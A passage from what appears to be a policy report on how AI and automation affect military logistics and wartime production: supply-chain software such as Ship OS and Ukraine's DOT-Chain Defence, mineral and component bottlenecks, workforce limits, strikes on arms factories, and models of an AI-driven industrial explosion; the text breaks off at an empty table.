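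Planners also forecast demand for a whole force, to decide how many of each part to hold and where. American planners now estimate demand from past use, reliability and the kinds of operation they expect, then typically stock enough to meet 95 to 99 percent of it, according to *Logistics Gray Swan* (Patrick O'Brien, Miller and colleagues, 2025). Civilian firms often hold as little as possible and count on regular deliveries, which O'Brien and his co-authors consider too risky for a military.

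Better placement of spare parts could reduce the number that must be held. Suppose each of ten bases needs an average of four of a certain part a month, with failures occurring at random. For a 95 percent chance of not running out during the month, each base must hold eight, or 80 in all. One central store serving all ten bases could offer the same chance with about 51, because high demand at one base is usually offset by low demand at another. But the central store helps only if transport can reach the bases quickly. Software that moves parts between bases as needs change offers some of the same saving, and also depends on fast transport.

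AI might improve the demand estimates themselves. Air University's *Application of AI for Global Transportation Planning* summarises a proposal to train deep-learning models on past supply requests, so that planners can send supplies before a unit asks for them. But most of those requests come from peacetime or small wars. If a major war uses up spares much faster, as McGrath and colleagues expect, the model would order too few.

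### Mapping suppliers

A repair yard may wait months for a valve because of a delay at a firm it has never heard of. To find such delays, software has to combine orders, stock records and delivery dates from many companies, match each part to the job that needs it, and flag parts that will arrive late. Managers can then decide which supplier to help or which job to do first.

The US Navy's largest attempt is Ship OS, a $448 million project with the data-software company Palantir, which the Navy announced in December 2025. The software draws on companies' business systems, old databases and data from daily operations, according to *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025). The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI* reports that it will cover parts ordering and delivery for two shipbuilders,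 three public shipyards and more than 100 suppliers, starting with submarines.

The U.S. Navy says that, in trials, the submarine builder Electric Boat cut schedule planning from 160 hours of work to under ten minutes, and Portsmouth Naval Shipyard cut material reviews from weeks to under an hour. These are the customer's own figures, and they cover office work. The planning time saved is about four weeks for one planner, while a submarine takes years to build. Faster planning would deliver a submarine sooner only if workers had been waiting for the plan, or if managers now replan often enough to avoid delays in the yard.

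The Navy has not yet reported a submarine that left the yard sooner because of Ship OS. "We have to prove the value," one of the program's backers told Breaking Defense (2025), adding that companies would take over the running costs after two years. In April, GAO (2026) recommended that the Pentagon improve its oversight of investments in the submarine industry, which Ship OS serves, and the Pentagon agreed.

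### Planning routes under attack

Planners moving an army need to know what to send, when it must arrive, which ships and aircraft are free, and how much each port can handle. In wartime they also need to estimate what the enemy will destroy on each route. The table compares two routes for a hypothetical cargo ship. In this example, the enemy attacks only on the outbound trip, a lost ship loses its cargo, and nobody replaces the ship.

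| Route | Round trip | Chance of loss per trip | Average loads delivered in 60 days | Average loads delivered in 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 days | 10% | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Long | 15 days | 2% | 3.8 | 10.5 |

The short route delivers more in a two-month war, but the long route delivers almost 40 percent more over six months. A planner who expects a quick victory will therefore choose the short route, which leaves the force short of ships if the war lasts longer. Software can compare thousands of such choices and repeat the work when a port closes, but its answer depends on the loss estimates people give it.

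American planners first used a tool of this kind in war during the winter of 1990–91. DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, grew out of a Pentagon research programme on AI, and its developers hurried it into service for the deployment against Iraq. According to *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992), each war plan rested on a huge database of units and cargo to move, and creating or changing a plan often took longer than the crisis it was meant for. Planners could wait days between testing a plan and correcting it, and DART cut that wait to minutes.

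Berliner and colleagues helped to build DART, but their account of it is modest. They acknowledge that other systems could already do everything DART did, more slowly. A US government report later credited DART with repaying thirty years of federal spending on AI. Even if that is right, the financial return doesn't measure how much sooner any tank or shell reached the Gulf.

Companies make similar claims for newer tools. ARTIV, from the American company DEFCON AI, helps to plan military airlift, and the company's Paul Selva told Breaking Defense (2024) that a run takes five to ten minutes. ARTIV uses no generative AI, partly because such models need so much data and computing power. In 2025 the company added a tool, designed for the military exercise Talisman Sabre, for planning movements by air, land and sea in areas under threat, according to a company announcement reproduced in TechIntelPro's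 *DEFCON AI Unveils Advanced Theater Distribution Tool for Talisman Sabre 2025* (2025). The announcement lists the tool's functions but gives no figure for cargo saved.

### Ukraine's online arms store

The most extensive wartime record comes from DOT-Chain Defence, an ordering system that works much like an online shop. Ukraine's Defence Procurement Agency opened it in July 2025 as a trial with 12 brigades. A unit receives a budget and orders drones or other equipment from a catalogue. The agency handles the contract, payment and delivery, according to *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military* (2026), published by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence. Units can also pay with points they earn for confirmed strikes. A destroyed tank was worth 40 points in 2025, according to *How DOT-Chain Defence is changing rules of game for Ukraine's drone industry* (2025). Soldiers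 rate the equipment they receive on a scale of one to five.

h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026) reports that by November 2026 units had received more than 1.5 million drones and other items through the system, worth over 100 billion hryvnias. The catalogue listed over 1,800 products from 300 Ukrainian makers. Items in stock arrived in eight days on average, and items made to order took about six weeks.

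How much faster this is depends on the comparison. The drone maker DEVIRO said in 2025 that units had previously waited seven to ten months. The Defence Procurement Agency (2025) said that deliveries in under two weeks were more than four times faster than its standard procedure, which suggests a normal wait of about two months. The six-week orders are therefore a large improvement on the waits DEVIRO described but a modest one on the agency's standard procedure. The eight-day figure also excludes production time, because those drones are already in the makers' warehouses.

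Speed matters especially for drones because they go out of date. The agency's director, Arsen Zhumadilov, has pointed out that units may need drones tuned to one radio frequency today and another tomorrow. A drone that arrives after the Russians have learned to jam it adds to the stock but not to the number of usable weapons, so faster ordering increases that number even if factories make no more. Faster ordering may also raise output, since Zhumadilov says that makers with regular orders through the system expanded production considerably in the first half of 2026, according to InternetUA's *Через DOT-Chain Defence військові за рік отримали понад мільйон дронів* (2026).

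In 2025 the ministry planned to supply 70 percent of drones through the system within a year, but by November 2026 the share was only one in five of those the agency buys. The rest still come through central purchasing. The ministry is now moving purchases to tenders that mainly reward the lowest price, and LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026), an interview with the project's head, raises the question of how this will affect units' freedom to choose.

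### Paparo's objection

In April 2025 Senator Joni Ernst asked Admiral Samuel Paparo what gaps he saw in the supply network for the Pacific. He answered that the fleet of supply ships met about 60 percent of the need, that 17 of those ships were laid up for lack of crews, and that there were too few tanker aircraft. Moving one Patriot battalion to the Middle East had taken 73 loads on C-17 transport aircraft. He said his headquarters used AI and that this was important, "but you cannot AI your way out of a materiel deficiency" (Senate Armed Services Committee 2025, transcript). Czinger quotes this remark in his case for flexible factories, but Paparo was answering a question about logistics.

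The numbers mostly support him. A fleet that meets 60 percent of the need would have to carry two thirds more with the same ships to close the gap. Better routes and fuller holds might provide some of that increase, but nothing in the trials so far suggests they could provide all of it. Software could have recommended keeping a Patriot battalion in the Middle East from the start, but it could not have reduced the 73 loads by much. It also cannot add to the 800 or so Patriot interceptors left in July 2026, although it can help commanders decide where to put them.

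Paparo's list also includes 17 ships without crews. Like the 45 aircraft out of action, they are already built but unavailable, and ships that needed fewer sailors would restore some of that capacity. The Washington Examiner's *Top commanders warn US unprepared for war with China* reports that Paparo asked Congress for sustainment "with an emphasis on autonomy and AI-driven systems", and he told the senators that he would welcome uncrewed supply craft. AI can therefore ease a shortage when equipment is idle or in the wrong place, but once a force is using nearly everything it has, only more production helps.

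### Bad data, jammed networks and cyberattack

All four uses depend on accurate records, which people often have to keep while tired or under fire. Berliner and colleagues expected DART to create a need for better data, because once planners could easily look at their databases, they would notice the errors.

An enemy can also cut the communications and transport that forecasting depends on. A forecast is useless to a base that cannot send its sensor readings or receive the part, and a force that has cut its spares because deliveries were reliable will run out sooner than one that kept them. O'Brien, Miller and colleagues list cyberattacks and transport outages among the disruptions for which the military must hold extra stock. The savings in the ten-base example are therefore largest when nobody is attacking the supply lines. A cautious force would use better forecasts to decide where to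 keep its stock, without reducing the total.

Gathering data in one place creates a further risk. A hacker who broke into a system like Ship OS could learn which supplier is weakest, or alter records so that parts go to the wrong yard. Ship OS comes with cybersecurity requirements, but the Navy's published time savings come from shipyards that no enemy was attacking. Ukraine's system, by contrast, has kept working in a country at war. It also needs less network access, since a unit has to connect only long enough to place an order.

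### Rich militaries and fast followers

Predictive maintenance favours rich militaries because they have larger fleets and more equipment with built-in sensors. A rise of ten percentage points in availability gives a force of 100 aircraft ten more that are ready to fly, and a force of ten aircraft one more. But money does not guarantee quick results, since the US military, the richest in the world, took two decades to get beyond scattered trials.

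Ordering and planning software spreads more easily. Ukraine's online arms marketplace grew from serving 12 brigades to more than 500 units in about fifteen months (Mukhina, 2026, *Fifteen months ago, Ukraine's online arms store for front-line units didn't exist*). Britain, Sweden, Denmark and Norway are studying it, and NATO, France and the United States have announced similar platforms, according to Ukraine's defence ministry. The software is useful in Ukraine because hundreds of competing manufacturers have drones in stock, and a government that copied it would still need such suppliers.

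Geography may matter as much as wealth. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have to move supplies across the Pacific, while China would fight close to its own factories and depots. AI that improved routing and the placement of stock would therefore help the United States more, provided its networks kept working. But China could use similar software to choose which American ships and ports to attack.

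## What automated factories still need, and who has it

As robots take over assembly, a state's wartime output depends more on who supplies its magnets, propellant and machine tools. Ordering software can spread from one state to another within months, but these inputs come from a small number of plants, and a faster assembly line only uses them up sooner. China supplies more of them than any other state, though it still depends on others for some.

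### What instant assembly would save

Suppose a missile takes 36 months from order to delivery. The manufacturer waits 30 months for the slowest part, then spends six months assembling and testing the missile. Automating the final plant would save at most six months, because the manufacturer would still have to wait for the part.

The table adds a second part that takes 24 months and assumes everything else arrives within 12. The manufacturer orders every part on the first day, so the slowest part it lacks determines the delay.

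| Change | Wait for parts | Assembly and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 months | 6 months | 36 months |
| Instant assembly, but two months of tests | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| Instant assembly and testing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Slowest part already in store | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Two slowest parts already in store | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Two slowest parts in store, instant assembly and testing | 12 | 0 | 12 |

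Stockpiling the part with the longest lead time would save six months, as much as the robots do, and stockpiling the two with the longest lead times would cut the wait from 36 months to 18. To deliver 50 extra missiles a month on the 18-month schedule, the manufacturer would need about 900 of the first part and 600 of the second to supply the line until new deliveries arrived. The robots' six-month saving also matters more once the parts are in stock, because it is a third of an 18-month wait but only a sixth of a 36-month one.

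Real lead times are similar. CSIS found manufacturing times of 25 to 51 months in the budget documents for critical American munitions.

Some of the remaining time goes on quality control. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a GAO finding that Lockheed Martin can build only six or seven of the US Navy's new hypersonic missiles a year, against a target of 12. GAO had earlier linked delays in the programme to "missing, inconsistent and unclear work standards". A programmed robot cannot make up for a vague instruction the way an experienced worker sometimes can.

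New suppliers also need approval, and someone has to pay for the tests. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2017 Annual Industrial Capabilities Report to Congress* (2018) found that established space programmes had little reason to take on the cost and risk of approving a new domestic source.

### Parts with one source

A Pentagon study from the 2010s, which Loidolt cites, examined the lower-tier suppliers of 35 key munitions and found that 98 percent of the critical parts they made came from a single or sole source. A sole source is usually the only firm able to make a part, while a single source is the only one the buyer uses, even though others could make it. The figure combines the two, so it does not show how many parts the Pentagon could have obtained elsewhere by paying another firm to qualify. It is also about ten years old, and some programmes have since added suppliers.

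The risk of relying on one supplier for each part grows with the number of parts. If a missile has 100 single-source parts, and each supplier has a one percent chance of a serious stoppage in a given year, the chance that at least one stops is 63 percent. With two independent suppliers for every part, the chance that both suppliers of at least one part stop falls to about one percent. Real suppliers are less independent than this assumes, because two motor makers may buy the same chemical from the same plant.

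The Pentagon has trouble seeing such links. It estimates that more than 200,000 suppliers help produce its weapons and other goods, but GAO found that the Pentagon's efforts to trace them reveal little about the firms that supply parts and raw materials. The Pentagon also estimates that it has lost more than 40 percent of its small-business suppliers over the past decade, according to War on the Rocks.

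AlixPartners and BCG, which both advise defence companies, disagree about how much these shortages matter. AlixPartners' *The missile supply chain crisis in numbers* argues that raising the share of usable parts by 10 percent at a sole supplier can deliver more missiles than a new assembly line. If a seeker plant holds output to 700 missiles a year, that improvement adds 70 and the new line adds none. BCG calls shortages of materials and components temporary symptoms, and says that American suppliers have repeatedly increased output. Its view fits the evidence from the 1940s, when German manufacturers found substitutes for ball bearings. But a temporary shortage can last years, as the wait for Stingers did, and a war may be over by then.

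### Propellant and explosives

Almost all American missiles use ammonium perchlorate in their propellant. Defense News (2018) reported that the only American source was running at 10 to 15 percent of capacity because demand was so low. That plant could have raised its output many times over, so the danger was relying on one site. The United States had two perchlorate makers until 1988, when a fire and explosions destroyed the PEPCON plant in Nevada.

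Rocket motor production is harder to expand. Northrop Grumman and L3Harris dominate it in the United States, and Loidolt quotes an estimate that about 1,000 lower-tier suppliers provide their materials and parts. The Pentagon has promised to invest $1 billion in L3Harris's missile business. Anduril opened a motor plant in Mississippi in August 2025 and, according to CSIS, expects to have capacity for up to 6,000 tactical motors a year by the end of 2026. If the new entrants succeed, the supply of perchlorate may become the next limit, since they will all need it.

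The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and has since bought much of it from Poland. In 2024 the army gave a $435 million contract for a new TNT plant in Kentucky to the American arm of Repkon, whose shell machines General Dynamics is now replacing at Mesquite. European gunpowder makers need nitrocellulose, which is usually made from short cotton fibres. The head of the German arms company Rheinmetall said in 2024 that Europe bought more than 70 percent of those fibres from China.

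Shortages of explosives favour states that kept large chemical and munitions plants after the Cold War, including Russia and North Korea. Revels and Uribe, two American army officers writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, estimate that North Korea has sent Russia up to 5.8 million rounds, which may be 40 percent of Russia's artillery shells. Those shells came from old plants that had little need for AI.

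### Rare earths and gallium

Manufacturers use several of the 17 rare earth metals to make strong magnets for missile guidance, fighter radars and drone motors. Mining the ore is easier than processing it. The metals are so chemically alike that refiners must repeat the same separation step hundreds of times, and then other specialised plants turn the metals into magnets.

China accounts for 69 percent of the world's rare earth mining, nearly 90 percent of refining and over 90 percent of magnet production, according to CSIS. A new mine in Australia or the United States therefore does little for a missile maker until someone also builds a refinery and a magnet plant.

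In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. In October China announced wider controls. These covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, and officials were to refuse most licences for foreign militaries. China agreed in November 2025 to suspend the October rules for a year, but exporters still needed licences under the April rules, and CSIS reports that exports stayed erratic in the following months.

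The United States bought 71 percent of its rare earth imports from China between 2021 and 2024. The US government has since announced about $7.6 billion in loans, grants and other support for rare earth projects, four times as much as in the previous five years. American output of rare earth compounds and metals rose from 95 tons in 2022 to 8,900 tons in 2025, but CSIS still expects rebuilding the industry to take several years. Japan's experience supports that estimate. After China cut off Japan's supplies during a dispute in 2010, Japan paid for mining and refining elsewhere, and took about a decade to cut China's share of its imports from roughly 90 percent to 60 percent.

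Gallium production is even more concentrated, since China makes about 99 percent of the world's raw supply. Refiners extract it as a by-product of turning bauxite into alumina. Chip makers use it in gallium nitride, a material that lets radars and jammers put out more power. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban for a year in November 2025.

American factories use only about 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, so a government could store several years' supply in one building. Many of the minerals in weapons are also needed in small quantities and come from few sources, so a state can stockpile them against an embargo for far less than it would cost to build a whole industry. Washington has begun stockpiling with Project Vault, a $12 billion reserve of 60 minerals. A government cannot store unused factory time, so a shortage of motor plants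 or seeker lines is harder to fix.

Export controls help China most in the first year or two of a war, before its opponents build substitutes, and least against states with full stockpiles. In the podcast *The Record Budgets and Missing Suppliers Shaping America's Munitions Ramp*, Andersen, Daniels and colleagues (2026) debate whether control of minerals could stop American munitions production altogether. Weapons use a small share of the world's magnets, so a government could send its non-Chinese supply to arms makers first and leave car makers short.

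### Machines, chips and power

Automated factories still need machine tools and robot parts. China makes roughly a third of the world's machine tools, and Japan and Germany are strong in the most precise ones and in the electronics that control them. Each joint of a large robot needs a precision gear that turns the fast spin of a small motor into a slow, strong movement. The Japanese company Nabtesco says it makes about 60 percent of those gears for medium and large industrial robots, though Chinese gear makers are gaining market share. The research group Epoch AI has estimated how far robot parts could limit a rapid build-up.

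Chip shortages affect weapons production sooner than AI, because missiles are destroyed along with their chips, while robots and data centres use theirs for years. A state that loses access to chips soon builds fewer missiles, but it can keep running its existing robots and data centres long after it can no longer add more. Most weapons use older chips, which China makes in volume. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, whose factories rely on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and the machines for making them to China. These restrictions have put China behind in AI hardware, but a war over Taiwan could cut off both sides' supply of the most advanced chips.

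Weapons production needs little electricity. Aluminium is one of the most electricity-intensive materials in an aircraft. Smelting it takes about 15 megawatt-hours a tonne, so 100,000 tonnes would take 1.5 terawatt-hours, or 0.03 percent of annual US generation. Electricity matters more if a state also wants to run large data centres and automate civilian industry. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2024 its consumption grew by about as much as South Korea uses in a year.

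A reliable local electricity supply may matter more in wartime than the national total. In the spring of 2024, Russian attacks knocked out about nine gigawatts of Ukraine's generating capacity, roughly half of what it needed at the winter peak. A drone workshop can keep working with a petrol generator and soldering irons, but an automated plant would have to stop without a much larger backup supply.

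### The states compared

The table gives some of the usual measures of industrial strength. The robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) publication *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which covers 2025, and the military spending figures come from CSIS. The European Union's robot total is Germany's number divided by its 41 percent share of that total. The manufacturing, electricity and population figures are rounded from international statistics for 2023 and 2024. Working age means 15 to 64.

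| State | Share of world manufacturing | Robots installed, 2025 | Electricity generated (TWh) | People of working age (millions) | Military spending, 2025 (% of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 29% | 354,000 | 10,000 | 985 | 1.7 (official) |
| United States | 17% | 38,500 | 4,400 | 223 | 3.1 |
| European Union | 16% | About 60,000 | 2,700 | 285 | n/a |
| Japan | 5% | 36,200 | 1,000 | 73 | 1.4 |
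| South Korea | 3% | 30,000 | 600 | 36 | n/a |
| Russia | 2% | n/a | 1,200 | 95 | 7.5 |
| Iran | Under 1% | n/a | 380 | 63 | n/a |
| Israel | Under 1% | n/a | 75 | 6 | 7.8 |
| Ukraine | Under 1% | n/a | 100 | 25 | 39.6 |

China leads on almost every measure of physical production. It installed 59 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, and its own companies supplied 55 percent of them, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Installations in metal and machinery, the civilian industry closest to arms making, rose by 44 percent. China's size explains part of this lead. For every million people of working age, it installed about 360 robots in 2025, compared with 830 in South Korea, 500 in Japan and 170 in the United States. China's main weaknesses are advanced chips and its dependence on seaborne oil and ore, which an enemy navy could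 try to block. Its official military budget is widely believed to understate its actual spending, and outsiders know little about how many missiles it makes.

The United States is strong in AI, chip design and money. In 2025 it passed Japan to become the second-largest buyer of robots. The administration's 2027 budget request would raise military spending to about 4.6 percent of GDP, though public debt is already above 120 percent of GDP. The country can carry that debt more easily than other countries could because it borrows in its own currency and investors worldwide want dollars. It is weakest in shipbuilding, minerals and small suppliers of missile parts.

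Russia's share of world manufacturing is small, but it has energy, metals, explosives and a government willing to spend heavily. Its public debt is only about 20 percent of GDP, but that figure understates its financial strain, because sanctions keep Russia out of most foreign lending, and CSIS points out that the state makes banks lend to arms companies outside the defence budget. More automation would ease Russia's shortage of workers but make it more dependent on Chinese machines.

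The European Union manufactures about as much as the United States and has ASML, German machine tools and many robots. In 2024 Western Europe had 267 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, compared with 204 in North America and 131 in Asia, according to the IFR's *Press Releases*. But new installations in the EU fell by 11 percent in 2025, according to Popa's *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (2026). European governments also buy separately, each with its own requirements, which keeps production runs short. However, CSIS reports that the military budgets of European NATO members rose faster in 2025 than in any year since 1953.

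Japan and South Korea have skills that automation makes more valuable. Both make robots, precision parts and ships, and South Korea also makes the memory chips that AI needs. But both countries import nearly all their oil and gas and are within range of Chinese or North Korean missiles. Japan also has public debt of over 200 percent of GDP.

Small states cannot make everything, so how long they can fight depends on what others will supply. Ukraine has inventive drone makers, and allies who pay for much of its defence. Israel has a strong technology industry but buys its combat aircraft from the United States. Iran has learned under sanctions to build missiles and drones from parts it can smuggle or copy, and it has 63 million people of working age, but it has little access to the best chips and machines. AI design tools could help all three make more of their own weapons. Cheaper robots would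 help only if someone sold them the robots and spare parts during a war.

### Soldiers and factory workers

A state with few people gains from automation, but the gain is easy to overstate. Suppose a country has five million people of working age, of whom 500,000 serve in the forces and 250,000 make arms. Robots that halve the arms workforce would free 125,000 people. If the army were losing 10,000 more people a month than it could recruit, those workers could replace a little over a year of losses, provided that all of them were fit to fight. A 10 percent rise in output per worker in the rest of the economy would free about 390,000 people, roughly three times as many.

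South Korea has the most robots per factory worker in the world, but its army shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025, to roughly 450,000, largely because there were fewer young men to conscript. Robots have replaced workers on its car and electronics lines but have not replaced its infantry. Ukraine also still needs soldiers. Its drones do much of the killing that artillery used to do, yet in 2024 it had to lower its minimum draft age for men from 27 to 25. Uncrewed weapons may eventually reduce this need, but as Harrison observed of American drones, they still need many people to operate and repair them.

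Ageing does less harm to factories than to armies, because a 58-year-old can supervise robots but is unlikely to fight in a trench. The International Federation of Robotics expects labour shortages to keep pushing companies to buy robots. The United Nations projects that by 2050 the working-age population will fall by about a quarter in China and about a third in South Korea, but change little in the United States. Automation could let China keep its factories running as its workforce shrinks. China would still have far more young men than any likely opponent except India, so ageing would be a bigger military problem for South Korea, Japan and much of Europe.

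### What allies can pool

Allies can share orders, factories and stores of materials. Revels and Uribe argue that the United States cannot sustain a long, drone-heavy war alone and should make drones, decoys and ships with its allies. A plant in Japan or Australia is closer to a Pacific war than one in Arkansas, so an enemy has a shorter supply route to attack. The United States and Australia agreed in 2025 to co-produce GMLRS rockets and 155-millimetre shells.

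Shipbuilding is the clearest case, with China accounting for 53 percent of world output and the United States for 0.1 percent. South Korea and Japan build most of the rest. The South Korean company Hanwha has agreed to invest $5 billion in its Philadelphia yard and already repairs American naval vessels in South Korea. Together, the United States and these two allies come much closer to China's output than the United States does alone, but the Korean and Japanese yards would be early targets in a war with China.

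Co-production helps less when every plant needs the same part. Japan could not increase its output of PAC-3 missiles because all the seekers came from Alabama. A new assembly line in Germany or Poland would have depended on the same supply, so allies need to duplicate the seeker line as well. Allies also compete with each other for finished missiles, since about half of PAC-3 production goes abroad.

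Revels and Uribe found few established drone makers among America's allies in the Indo-Pacific, and they warn that relying on allies gives them leverage. Opponents of the United States pool resources too. Russia has relied on Iranian drone designs, North Korean shells and Chinese machine tools, so its scarce inputs came from states that Ukraine could not attack.

### Attacks on weapons plants

Ukraine and Israel have both tried to reduce an enemy's replacement rate by striking its factories. Ukraine's attack on the Russian drone plant at Alabuga did little lasting damage. In April 2024 a light aircraft converted into a drone flew about 1,200 kilometres and hit a workers' dormitory. Production kept growing, and Revels and Uribe put Alabuga's capacity at over 5,000 drones a month. A long-range drone carries a small warhead, and a large factory can work around a damaged hall.

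Smaller plants with no substitute have proved more fragile. In April 2025 Ukrainian drones twice hit a factory in Saransk that was Russia's only maker of optical fibre, which both armies use to guide drones that jamming cannot stop. The factory reportedly stopped production, and Russian drone makers turned to Chinese fibre. In October 2024 Israeli aircraft destroyed about a dozen planetary mixers, which blend propellant for Iran's solid-fuel missiles. Israeli officials told Axios that Iran could not make the mixers itself and would need at least a year to resume production. After more strikes in June 2025, the Associated Press reported from satellite images that Iran was rebuilding the sites but probably still lacked mixers.

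Strikes on factories do not destroy missiles that have already left them. Iran still fired 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days of the war in 2026. An attack on production matters less the more a state relies on its stockpile. In the earlier example of two states that each fire 20 missiles a day, the state with the larger stockpile would last 100 days instead of 111 if an enemy stopped its production, while the state with the higher output would last 40 days instead of 67. A state that uses automation to replace stockpiles with output is therefore more vulnerable to attacks on its plants.

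Dispersal has protected Ukraine's small drone workshops, but larger sites are riskier. In August 2025, Russian missiles hit a nearly finished Turkish drone factory near Kyiv. Dispersal also doesn't protect the supply of parts. Most of the workshops need parts from China, which could stop more of them by restricting exports than Russia could with a missile.

Automated plants would be harder to disperse, because expensive machines pay for themselves only if they are kept running, and replacing a specialised machine can take a year or more. But they would expose fewer people to attack. A Ukrainian strike on the Kupol arms plant in Izhevsk in July 2025 killed three people and injured dozens, and a government short of skilled workers cannot easily replace them.

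### Why national totals predict poorly

Total manufacturing output can be a poor guide to wartime output, as the war in Ukraine shows. The European Union's factories produce about eight times as much as Russia's by value. Yet by early 2024 Russia was making far more artillery shells, and the EU had fallen well short of the million it had promised Ukraine. Much of European industry makes cars, medicines and machinery, and the factories' owners had no orders for shells. Russia had the plants, the explosives and a government that could order the plants to run at night.

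Estimates of how far China's shipbuilding capacity exceeds that of the United States vary widely. *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition* puts it at 232 times the American level, a former Pentagon official quoted in MITRE's *Revitalizing National Security Supply Chains* (2025) puts it at 370 times, and the shares that Revels and Uribe cite imply 530 times. These figures mostly measure capacity to build merchant ships, which would be very useful for moving an army, but they are a poor guide to submarine construction, where American yards are far more capable.

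*Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base for Systems Competition* also cites a projection that China will have 45 percent of world manufacturing by 2030 and the United States 11 percent, which would be a very fast change from 29 and 17 percent. Capacity for simple weapons depends heavily on orders, so the paper's estimate that American firms can make 20,000 to 30,000 drones a year is already a poor guide now that the Pentagon plans to field 300,000 by the end of 2027.

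Counts of foreign suppliers also don't measure how hard each supplier would be to replace. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an analysis in which Chinese firms made up over 9 percent of the major subcontractors on Pentagon contracts. That share would be alarming if those firms made the only suitable magnets, but a nuisance if they made brackets that another shop could produce in a week.

Governments also differ in how well they direct what they have. In 1942 the US War Production Board tried to track 36 materials through the whole economy. Paperwork overwhelmed contractors, the army and navy ignored the limits, and the board switched to allocating only steel, aluminium and copper, which worked better. AI could make detailed tracking easier now, if the data existed. The Pentagon's logistics systems include six separate sets of planning software that cannot exchange data, and many small manufacturers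 have not connected their machines to the internet. In November 2026 GAO found that the Pentagon had no overarching plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need (Peck, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*, 2026).

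## Models of a fully automated economy

Current manufacturing shares, robot counts and electricity output would be a poor guide to a war in the 2030s or 2040s if industry could multiply itself before then. Several researchers think it could once machines can do all physical work, and they have built models to estimate how fast. No fully automated industry exists to test these models against, but they can be used to estimate how early a smaller state would have to automate to overtake a larger one.

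Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) argues that this is because a company that builds a second factory must find people to staff it. Binder, a physicist by training who works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, considers the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost. He expects AGI to run robots too, so factories could make their own workers as well as their machines. Each new factory would then help build the next, and output would grow exponentially. The usual measure of the speed of this growth is the doubling time, the time output takes to double.

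### From better-run workshops to robot factories

Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. In the first, AI would direct human workers, watching them through cameras and telling them how to work better. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold, with a factor of two from better workers, three from better-run firms, and two from office staff moving to manual jobs.

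Ten times looks far too high. In Binder's figures for American factories, a plant near the top of its industry makes about 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he thinks AI could close only about a third of the differences between plants. More workers would also need more machines and steel. American plants that adopted AI before 2021 lost productivity at first.

In the next stage, robots would replace the human workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial speed of this growth in two ways. One compares factories' annual output with the value of their buildings and equipment. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all that added value took the form of new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. They expect night work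 and better management to cut the doubling time to a year or less.

The other estimate is based on how soon a robot earns back its price. A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night as well as the best people might do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots that fast would mean building new factories in weeks. Allowing for the cost of factories gives a doubling time of one to two years, which they shorten to about one because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price. This method is the weaker of the two, as they acknowledge, and the wage it relies on would fall as robots multiplied. Their final, looser estimate for the real world is a few years, compared with the six years the world's stock of robots most recently took to double.

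The final stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar suggest doubling times of days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats. They have no design for such machines, so a defence planner can learn little from this stage.

### An economy of machines and steel

Binder uses a more detailed method, input-output analysis, which records what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed it in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points, and military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize.

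A hypothetical economy that makes only machines and steel illustrates how automated production can grow. It has 100 identical machines, half in machine works and half in steelworks. Each machine in the machine works builds two new machines a year, using 10 tonnes of steel for each. Each machine in the steelworks makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. The machine works therefore build 100 new machines in a year, using all 1,000 tonnes of steel that the steelworks produce. At the end of the year the economy has 200 machines and can repeat the process at twice the scale.

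If every machine needs an operator and the country has only 100 operators, the new machines stand idle. Robots remove that limit, but building them takes steel and work that could have gone into more machines. If each machine needs a robot that takes a fifth as much steel and work to build as the machine does, the economy can add only 83 machines with their robots, so it grows by 83 percent a year instead of 100.

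For any number of industries, the balance is

x = A x + D x + g B x

where x lists each industry's yearly output, A the goods it uses up per unit of output, D the goods that replace worn-out equipment, B the equipment it must hold, and g the growth rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest g such an economy can sustain. In the example without robots, x is 100 machines and 1,000 tonnes of steel, nothing wears out, and g is 1.

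Weapons can't produce more machines, so making them slows this kind of growth. If the government took 40 percent of the machine works' output for arms, the stock of machines would grow by 60 percent a year instead of 100. A state at war would have to choose between making more weapons now and making many more later.

Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, applies the equation to American tables for 2017 covering 398 industries, with robots and computing added. He assumes that machines do the work people did and that production methods otherwise stay the same. The table shows his doubling times, with each row adding a complication to those above it.

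| Assumption added | Plants keep present hours | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
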